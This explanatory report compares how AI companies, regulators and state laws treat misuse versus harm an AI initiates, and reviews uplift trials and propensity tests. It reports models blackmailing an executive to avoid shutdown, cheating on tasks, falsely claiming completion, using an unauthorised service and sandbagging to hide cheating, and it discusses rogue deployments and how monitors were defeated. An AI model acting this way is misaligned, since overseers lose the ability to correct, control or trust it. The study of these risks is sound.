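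The threshold for new weapons concerns expertise that is hard to buy. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading universities, which would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-class specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace that specialist throughout the project, from designing the agent to releasing it. The company revised this wording in May 2026 to match the threat more closely. The model does more of the work than in the threshold for known weapons, but a human team still wants the weapon and directs the project.

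For weapons, developers should argue that AI does not make certain people significantly more likely to do harm. For misaligned AI, they should show that the systems will not carry out sabotage at all, without comparing the risk to a baseline. One would expect this difference if removing the AI also removes the actor, and it means that the whole risk from misaligned AI counts, rather than only an increase.

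The misalignment threshold depends on how an AI system is used as well as what it can do. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. The same model could fall below the threshold in a customer's chat window and above it inside an AI company, where Anthropic expects the danger to appear first. A model used there could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

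For weapons, Anthropic plans to keep at least its existing ASL-3 protections, including controls against theft and classifiers (smaller programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers). For misaligned AI, it plans to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, describing its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. It expects to meet its own recommendation to the industry in both cases, but doesn't guarantee that it will. For misalignment, one reason it gives no guarantee is that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. The misalignment threshold therefore carries a weaker promise, mainly a duty to investigate and publish rather than named protections, though it does oblige the company to estimate a risk that it could once have left for later.

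Only the automated research threshold covers both human and AI actors. A developer whose model reaches it should be able to rule out catastrophe caused by users backed by a leading state, by its own staff up to the chief executive, or by models that have acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic adds that AI systems might by then be doing much of the research behind the safety assessment, so analysts would have to consider whether those systems had tampered with the evidence.

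### OpenAI's tracked and research categories

The thresholds in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describe what an AI system might "help someone do or might be able to do on its own", so they allow for both human and AI actors. The framework's categories do not cover these two possibilities equally.

OpenAI focuses most on three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A risk is net new if, without frontier AI, people using tools such as those available in 2021 could not have produced the outcome at that scale, at that cost, or as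 that type of threat actor.

The net-new condition is a test of uplift, and an AI acting alone always meets it, because that AI would not exist without frontier AI. OpenAI stopped tracking most forms of autonomy for another reason, which was that it considered the threat models not yet mature enough. Its first framework graded "model autonomy" as a full category. The second split this category up, kept self-improvement as a tracked category, and moved the rest to a list of research categories.

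OpenAI's research categories lead mainly to further study. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. Another is autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model survives, copies itself, resists shutdown and breaks the law, whether under instructions or "at its own initiative". OpenAI limits this category to severe harm that the model does without using any ability from a tracked category. If the model used biological skills, its actions would come under the biology category, where the High threshold is about help to novices.

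The wording on biology is close to that of 2023. A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, beyond what unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would give them. It reaches Critical if it helps an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full engineering of a biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment. In the second case the model does the work, but the risk OpenAI attaches to the threshold is that the ability would proliferate, which again suggests concern about the people who would obtain it.

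Cybersecurity has a closer connection to the model's own behaviour than biology does. OpenAI noted that a model good at hacking, if it also had long-range autonomy, could get past the sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring that contain it. At the High threshold for cybersecurity, the company therefore requires protection against misuse before outside release and protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The biology row has no matching requirement for misalignment, but OpenAI does list a report on safeguards against misalignment as a potential response for models that combine long-range autonomy with a High rating in any tracked category, including biology.

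*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, welcomed the research categories but expressed concern that models would undermine their safeguards, which might be hard to notice.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to meet new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). It covers loss of control alongside weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of the company's own practice. An incident involving the AI company Hugging Face followed, as did early evidence that OpenAI's new Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework.

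The changes OpenAI described mostly addressed danger from the model itself during training and testing. The company had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, but now required it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol model. This added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment.

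OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed in September that Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical in cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set up a separate process for disclosing misaligned behaviour and published six reports. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* addressed misuse and misalignment together in its plan for models released to customers.

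### Google DeepMind's two adversaries

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed a similar course. The first version, in May 2024, included an autonomy level for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. Its biosecurity levels described models that enabled a non-expert or an expert to develop a biological threat.

In February 2025 Google DeepMind reorganised the framework around misuse and "deceptive alignment", the risk that an AI deliberately undermines human control. The misuse thresholds still described models helping people cause harm. A model would reach a deceptive alignment threshold if it understood its own situation well enough, and could act stealthily enough, that the company could no longer rule out this risk. Google DeepMind called the deceptive alignment part exploratory. It suggested automatically monitoring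 the model's written reasoning at the first threshold, and was still looking for a suitable defence for the next.

A third version followed in September 2025. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the test is whether a model gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional severe harm. The company also extended its misalignment procedures to models that could greatly speed up AI research, and acknowledged that such models might take harmful actions that nobody directed. Like Anthropic, it considered the model's own conduct when assessing research ability but still assessed weapons ability by the uplift a model gives people.

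The DeepMind researchers Shah, Irpan and colleagues explained the thinking behind this division most clearly, in the 2025 paper on technical safety discussed earlier. They treat the user as the adversary in misuse and the AI as the adversary in misalignment, because a misaligned AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. They put harm that an AI causes unknowingly in a separate category, mistakes.

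The word "knowingly" makes the boundary between misalignment and mistakes hard to apply. An agent that breaks into another firm's server while doing an office task might know that its developer would object, or it might have wrongly concluded that it had permission. Shah and colleagues would call the first case misalignment and the second a mistake, but the server's owner suffers the same intrusion in both. An incident investigator would have to establish what the model knew before deciding which category the incident belonged to and which set of defences had failed.

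### Federal guidance and the European code

US federal guidance narrowed between 2023 and 2024. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined "dual-use foundation models" partly by three examples of serious danger: a model might make it much easier for non-experts to obtain weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through its own deception.

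The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, then drafted guidance for developers of these models, titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). NIST published the first draft in July 2024 and a revised draft in January 2025. The guidance advises developers to identify who might misuse a model and what harm they might do, estimate how much the model would help them, protect its weights from theft, and watch for misuse after release. The definition of these models had included evasion of human control, but AI 800-1 openly covered only misuse and so left out the AI as an actor. President Trump revoked the executive order a few days after the second draft appeared.

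The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers both kinds of risk. It gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

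For weapons, the code refers to models that enable attacks or accidents, including by lowering the barriers for malicious actors. For loss of control, it refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible causes it lists include misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to goal changes. The code does not require that any user wanted the result.

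The code also lists a model's propensities, separately from its capabilities, as possible sources of risk. One is "lawlessness", a tendency to act without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have. Developers have to consider these propensities when identifying risks in general, not only loss of control. A developer assessing weapons risks could therefore ask whether its model is inclined to use its weapons capabilities itself, as well as whether it would help someone else do so. But the weapons category mainly concerns malicious people, so a developer could also satisfy its wording with a conventional study of uplift.

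### Acts that would be crimes if a human committed them

American state law goes furthest in describing an AI as the one that acts. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things:

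- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The model is the grammatical subject throughout. In the first item it is an assistant, and in the other two it acts.

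The comparison with a human in the second item solves a drafting problem. Crimes such as murder and theft usually require a state of mind as well as an act. A purely accidental killing is not murder, and taking a coat is not theft if you honestly believe it is yours. A machine cannot commit a crime in the legal sense, and lawmakers had no agreed way to say what a machine intends. The clause avoids both problems by covering conduct that would be one of the listed crimes if a person had done it. It identifies events that a developer must plan for, without making the AI or its developer guilty of those crimes.

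The clause leaves unclear how much of the model's apparent knowledge the imaginary human should share, which makes some cases hard to judge. For example, an agent might misread its instructions and move a large sum out of a company's account. A human who shared the agent's mistaken belief may not be a thief, but the same transfer looks like theft if the human knows what an ordinary accountant would know.

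The words about human oversight don't separate misuse from AI-initiated harm either. If a criminal ordered an agent to extort money and then left it unsupervised for a week, its conduct could fall under the clause even though a human wanted the harm. An agent that began extorting people unasked could fall under it too. California's test is whether anyone was meaningfully in charge while the model acted, regardless of who first had the idea. This suits a law about what developers must prepare for, but an analyst who counted incidents under the clause would still have to sort them by cause.

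California's law also excludes risks from information that the public can already get, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. This exception fits the first item but hardly affects the other two, because the harm there comes from what the model does.

Developers must also report certain incidents to the state, including a loss of control that causes death or injury. They must report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even if no one has been hurt.

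New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, took a similar approach. In the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, a "critical harm" meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a weapon of mass destruction, or from a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and whose conduct would be a crime if a human had committed it. The act covered any crime under the state's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, rather than a list of particular offences, so it could cover a model that acted recklessly without intending harm.

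The weapons clause in that version referred to the creation or use of a weapon without specifying who created it, so on its face it would apply to a terrorist using a chatbot and to an AI that made the weapon itself. California's first item applies only if the model assists someone, although an AI that killed people with its own weapon would probably fall under the wording about murder. New York's list of reportable safety incidents also included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this gave clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's.

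Both clauses come from an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill covered models acting with "limited" human oversight, a looser condition than the later wording, which applies only when there is no meaningful oversight.

### Separate from the start, and slower to take effect

Of these documents, only NIST's guidance omits the AI as an actor. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included some form of autonomy in their first frameworks, and the European and state texts cover it too. But the companies treated autonomy differently from misuse. All three later removed or downgraded their first autonomy thresholds, and Anthropic's main duties concerning misalignment took effect well after its weapons safeguards. Anthropic gave a list of tasks for autonomy in 2023, so autonomy was not always the vaguer category. The connection between autonomy and weapons is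 weak in biology and stronger in cybersecurity, where a model's hacking skill directly affects whether its developer can contain it.

The companies had reasons to address misuse first. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were essentially chat interfaces, whereas by 2026 they could use computers and take long series of actions. A chatbot could already give a dangerous answer to a malicious question, and researchers could compare people who had the chatbot with people who did not. A model that could not work alone for an hour was unlikely to carry out sabotage, and researchers studying its secret intentions would have had little to measure. Starting with misuse also produced practical results. Anthropic says its weapons threshold led it to develop better classifiers, and some other companies introduced similar ones.

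Misuse proved harder to measure than this argument implies. By February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Thresholds for human uplift and for dangerous research ability became hard to judge at about the same time.

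The stronger argument for separate categories is that malicious users and misaligned models need different defences, as Shah and colleagues also held. OpenAI's framework lists the claims a developer might try to establish for each risk. The claims about malicious users concern refusals, monitoring and vetted access. For a misaligned model, a developer might show that it cannot carry out the harm alone, that it follows human values and instructions, that overseers would stop it, or that it lacks the permissions it would need.

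The difference in when these duties apply is harder to justify, though, because different defences can be required at the same time. Outsiders usually cannot misuse a model until its release, so it is reasonable to require protection against them by then. But a model can take harmful actions as soon as its developer connects it to tools, which may be months earlier, during training or testing. OpenAI's framework partly addressed this by requiring safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. Even so, in August 2026 the company had to extend its monitoring to many more training and testing runs.

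Anthropic's policy now includes a deadline for publishing risk analyses that applies whether or not a model is released. The company promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed. Because the 30 days start only when Anthropic itself makes that determination, the promise depends on earlier testing to detect the risks.

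## Experiments on people using AI and on AI acting alone

A company that defines a weapons threshold by how much a model helps novices needs an uplift trial with novices. In an uplift trial, researchers set people a task, give a randomly chosen group an AI model, and compare that group's results with those of people who have no model. If a company has to argue that its models will not carry out sabotage, it needs model-only tests, in which researchers put the AI in a situation and record what it does.

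*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. The largest laboratory trial so far supports this caution.

### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI would help novices learn the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, about four-fifths of them undergraduates. The virus was one that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells.

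All participants first had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to work with AI and 76 to work without it. The AI group could use the ordinary internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other group could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, but the researchers blocked its access to AI.

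The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory and received no instruction except on safety. For each task they had only a goal, so they had to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

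The trial had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing the virus, and measuring RNA. Its preregistered main outcome was the share of people who completed the middle three. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so.

The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people finished that the data are compatible both with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter and with AI raising it more than two and a half times.

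The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. This comparison is weaker evidence because people may drop out for reasons connected with the help they received, which would leave groups that are no longer random.

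Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also split the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps and found that 21 of the steps were completed by more of the AI group than of the group without AI. AI seems to have helped people start and get further, but not to have helped more of them finish within eight weeks. With more time, some of that progress might have led to completed tasks.

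The researchers had planned the trial around much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The models' answers were part of the problem. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for DNA assembly the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The way participants used the models may also have held them back, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

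The trial also left out obstacles that a real attacker would face. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and they set the tasks as separate exercises instead of one continuous project. However, AI has improved since mid-2025, and people have had more practice with it. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Plans on paper and work at the bench

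Most earlier trials tested written work. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic published a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those without a model. Those using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high, a difference that was not statistically significant.

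Vaccaro and colleagues collected these and other figures from public studies of harmful tasks. The table lists some of them alongside the laboratory trial. The studies measured different things, so the ratios give only a rough comparison.

| What people did | AI model | Result with AI divided by result without it | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned biological attacks, in 15 teams | Not named | 0.94 | No |
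| Researched steps towards a biological threat | Not named | 1.15 | No |
| Drafted plans to acquire a biological weapon | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | No |
| Drafted plans to acquire a biological weapon | Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Completed the three core laboratory tasks | Several from mid-2025 | 0.79 | No |

The figures vary even for the same model. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave a statistically significant ratio of 2.1 for drafting such plans, but when the company included that model in the May 2025 trial, the ratio was 1.5 and not significant.

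The highest figure comes from tasks done on a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a study of 57 novices who were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it. They used models of about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, where the estimated gain on a typical task was only 1.4-fold. Written tests concentrate on the part of the work that language models do best. Participants can also raise their scores on these tests by copying the model's answers, but copying an answer is not enough to keep cells alive.

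Laboratory trials before 2026 were too small to support firm conclusions. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports results consistent with some uplift, but notes that measuring its size would take more participants. The paper argues that such studies cannot rely on conventional statistical significance and should combine numbers with close observation of what people do.

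### The case for uplift as a core safety measure

Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift trials to become a routine part of safety testing, in part because the alternatives don't test what people can do with a model's help. Fixed sets of questions test only what the model knows. Expert raters judge its answers without trying to use them. Red teams, which try to draw harmful output from a model, usually stop once they have it, so they don't learn whether anyone could act on it or could have found the same information with a search engine.

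Their proposed measure is the ratio in the table above:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

If people have no chance of succeeding unaided, the denominator is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny. They also suggest a second ratio, whose denominator is the score of people alone or of the AI alone, whichever is higher. Suppose that people alone score 20, the AI alone scores 60, and people with the AI also score 60. U is then 3, but the second ratio is 1. A developer who calculated only U would report a large uplift and miss that the AI scores just as well without people.

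In safety testing, missing a dangerous model is a worse error than a false positive, which is what behavioural scientists mainly guard against. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest increase that matters, such as a fivefold increase. They also object to treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety, and want researchers to test instead whether the effect lies below a limit set beforehand.

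By that standard, the laboratory trial is more informative than its headline suggests. Under the trial's conditions, its confidence interval excludes a fivefold increase in the chance of completing the core tasks, but not a doubling. Whether this is reassuring depends on how many malicious novices there are and how much damage one of them could do, which no trial of this kind can measure.

Uplift trials take too long to keep up with new models. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026 on models from the previous summer. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. This would need far more trials than exist. The laboratory results also suggest that the relationship is weak, since the models did very well on biology benchmarks but helped novices only modestly.

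### What an uplift trial decides in advance

The participants in the laboratory trial were paid volunteers working toward goals the researchers set, and none of them wanted a weapon. This design is reasonable for estimating misuse, because analysts can estimate the number of malicious people separately. But because the researchers supplied the intent, they cannot learn anything about it from the results.

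A person also stood between the model and the outcome throughout. Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, decided which answers to believe, and did all the physical work. The trial gave the models no way to start a project of their own or take an action that nobody had requested.

The trial's null result for novices therefore provides no evidence about what a model would do alone. The novices may have failed because they asked poor questions or could not spot a wrong answer, and neither obstacle would arise in the same form for an AI agent working directly with software. But an agent that could not do physical lab work could not have grown the cells.

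Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a condition in which the AI works alone. This would fill part of this gap by measuring how well the model performs a harmful task assigned by a researcher, but it would not test whether the model would ever start such a task unasked.

### Testing ability and inclination separately

Researchers who study a model by itself usually run two kinds of test. To measure capability, they tell the model to do something harmful, give it suitable tools, try to get its best performance and count its successes. To measure propensity, they give it an ordinary assignment, leave a harmful action available and count how often it takes that action. They don't tell it to take the action, because the test is meant to measure how often the model does so without being told.

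Reports often cover only people using AI or only AI acting alone. In September 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5. METR used five tasks over ten working days to help judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR states that the summary does not assess the model's alignment.

But the two measurements can interfere with each other. In June, METR (2026) began testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test or using prohibited methods as cheating. One example was extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's capability score depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which the model had cheated. METR added that the cheating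 rate could also depend on how the instructions were worded, not only on the model.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic ran the best-known propensity experiments of 2025, and *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints its account of them. In one simulation, a Claude model working for a company learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. The model threatened to reveal the affair to his wife and superiors.

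Anthropic ran similar simulations on models from all the major developers. When the models had enough autonomy and met obstacles to their goals, some from every developer took harmful actions associated with disloyal employees, including blackmail and corporate espionage. In extreme scenarios, they took actions that could have led to a death. Anthropic called this "agentic misalignment", meaning that a model independently and intentionally chooses a harmful action. At the time, Anthropic knew of no real case.

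The experiments showed that models could take harmful actions without being told to cause harm, which no uplift trial could have shown. Because the researchers designed scenarios that combined a threat, a secret and a deadline, the results do not establish how often this would happen in a real office.

Tests of newer models have produced much evidence of more mundane misconduct. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible programming task in 29% of samples. The two models before it did so in 10% and then 7% of samples, so newer models were not steadily becoming more honest on this test. In the experiments on cheating teammates described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna usually did. Recent models evidently differ a good deal, so a result for one is a poor guide to the others.

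### METR's survey of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) combined evidence on ability and inclination. It assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR examined whether those agents could start a rogue deployment, in which AI agents keep working by themselves without any person's permission or knowledge, and how well such a deployment would withstand attempts to find it and shut it down.

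Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes as it works through a problem). The companies also supplied private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and plans to repeat the exercise periodically, instead of testing one model at its release.

The report sorts its evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt any) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards). A single score would not show whether the company was safe because its agents were incapable of harm, because they didn't attempt it, or because a monitor would stop them. The evidence also has to come from different sources, because testing a model in isolation doesn't show what permissions its developer has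 given it.

To assess agents' means, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of their own use of AI. Agents were strongest where they could easily check their progress. One benchmark, MirrorCode, requires an agent to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed versions of this task that would take a person weeks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that they were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

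AI models did very poorly in some tests. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a broadcast by a careers organisation that focuses on AI risk, describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could. It made nothing in four attempts. In another test, the best of Anthropic's internal models did little better than chance at distinguishing good plans for evading the company's oversight from bad ones.

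To assess motive, METR relied mainly on incidents from company reports, private disclosures and its own tests. It rated each incident on how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and on how far it went to conceal this. It also considered what the companies' training methods rewarded. It gave little weight to propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of misalignment.

Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. On one programming task that METR had made especially difficult, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In another case, the same model had instructions to use a particular AI service, but the account had run out of credit. After noting that the scoring would check only the output, it found a free model online and used that instead.

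This small episode indicates why an agent might start a rogue deployment without seeking power. Extra computing power makes it easier to finish a task, and training rewards a model for appearing to finish tasks. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power, but it found a short-term motive plausible.

To assess opportunity, METR examined the companies' monitoring. The most advanced models still depended on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitors that read this reasoning had a good chance of detecting a harmful plan. Real monitoring systems had caught many instances of bad behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher also spent about three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model, and he defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. However, monitors would have caught him almost immediately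 if they could have read his notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors as he did.

### Why small rogue deployments were plausible and robust ones were not

An agent often has the permissions of the employee who started it, so it may already be able to start a small rogue deployment by running other programs on the company's computers. The deployment may go unnoticed for a while if it uses no more computing power than the employee could and nobody looks closely. METR judged that agents at all four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start one.

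To last, a deployment would have to survive attempts to find it. The agents would need to spread, keep their access, coordinate without leaving suspicious records and give investigators a consistent story. A mistake at any point could expose the whole operation. If it took 200 steps and an agent had a 99% chance of getting each one right, the agent would complete them all only about 13% of the time. The agents METR tested were weakest at this kind of work. The researcher inside Anthropic expected a persistently misbehaving model to be discovered within days, or at most weeks.

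METR therefore concluded that the agents could not hide a large deployment from an active investigation or keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

"Plausibly" is a judgement, and METR attached no probability to it. The companies also had some influence over the evidence, since they could withdraw silently before approving the release of any private information and could redact or anonymise information that concerned them. METR disclosed these terms and acknowledged that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it could not solidly defend the claim and the claim was not important to its conclusions. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements.

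### Longer tasks by November 2026

Evidence on the means has moved quickly since then. The most widely cited measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long a task takes a human expert. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks, runs a model several times on each, and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the human time. The curve can be written as

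P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, P(t) is the model's chance of success, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. It also does not mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

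By spring 2026, METR's existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newer evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast but becoming harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In METR's original plot, time horizons had doubled every four months. At that pace, they would grow fourfold in the eight months between METR's survey of the companies and the update.

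The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that varying METR's assumptions about how long tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

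Time horizons are relevant to AI-initiated harm because they measure what a model can do without human help during a task. But the tasks are mostly self-contained, with clear criteria for success and no opponent trying to stop the model. A 50% success rate may be enough for an agent that can fail unnoticed and try again, but it may be far too low if the first failure prompts an investigation.

Progress on judgement is more relevant to whether rogue deployments could last. Newsroom America also reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 and similar models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The poor judgement that limited rogue deployments in March had improved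 by November but was still a weakness.

### What tests on models can miss

An AI's motive to cause harm is harder to measure than its means. To observe a harmful choice, researchers have to make one available, and that choice can look contrived. Anthropic's blackmail scenario left the model few other ways to avoid shutdown, whereas an office assistant normally has many ways to do its job. METR prefers incidents to staged scenarios, which avoids some of this artificiality, and researchers can also recreate real incidents in simulation. But incidents become known only when someone notices and reports them, so they are a poor basis for calculating how often they happen.

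A model may also recognise that it is being tested and might then behave better than it would in ordinary use, so the test would understate the risk. The test could overstate the risk if the model treats an improbable scene as fiction and plays along with a crime it would not commit in a real situation. More realistic tests reduce both errors, but a researcher who sees only the model's behaviour may not be able to tell which has occurred.

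The rate of misconduct depends heavily on which tasks researchers choose. Companies report far less cheating than the 80% METR saw from Claude Opus 4.6. 80,000 Hours attributes the gap to difficulty, since models cheat most on tasks that are very hard or impossible. Both figures can be accurate, but predicting how models behave in use also requires knowing how often customers set such tasks.

Severe misconduct may be too rare to appear in an experiment. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent test runs, its true rate of misconduct could still be as high as about 0.3%, using the standard statistical rule of dividing three by the number of runs. At that rate, 10 million runs would produce about 30,000 cases. More runs without misconduct would lower this upper limit, but realistic tests are expensive to repeat thousands of times.

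Even when researchers see a model do something harmful, its reasons may be unclear. Anthropic concluded that the blackmail came from deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion, partly because the models had written out their reasoning first. Such text is useful evidence, and sometimes it closely matches the behaviour. In one case that 80,000 Hours describes, a model obtained the answer key to its task, wrote that a perfect score might reveal the cheating, and then deliberately made its answer worse. But a model's written reasoning can also omit or misrepresent what influenced an action, and METR ran experiments on how misleading it can be.

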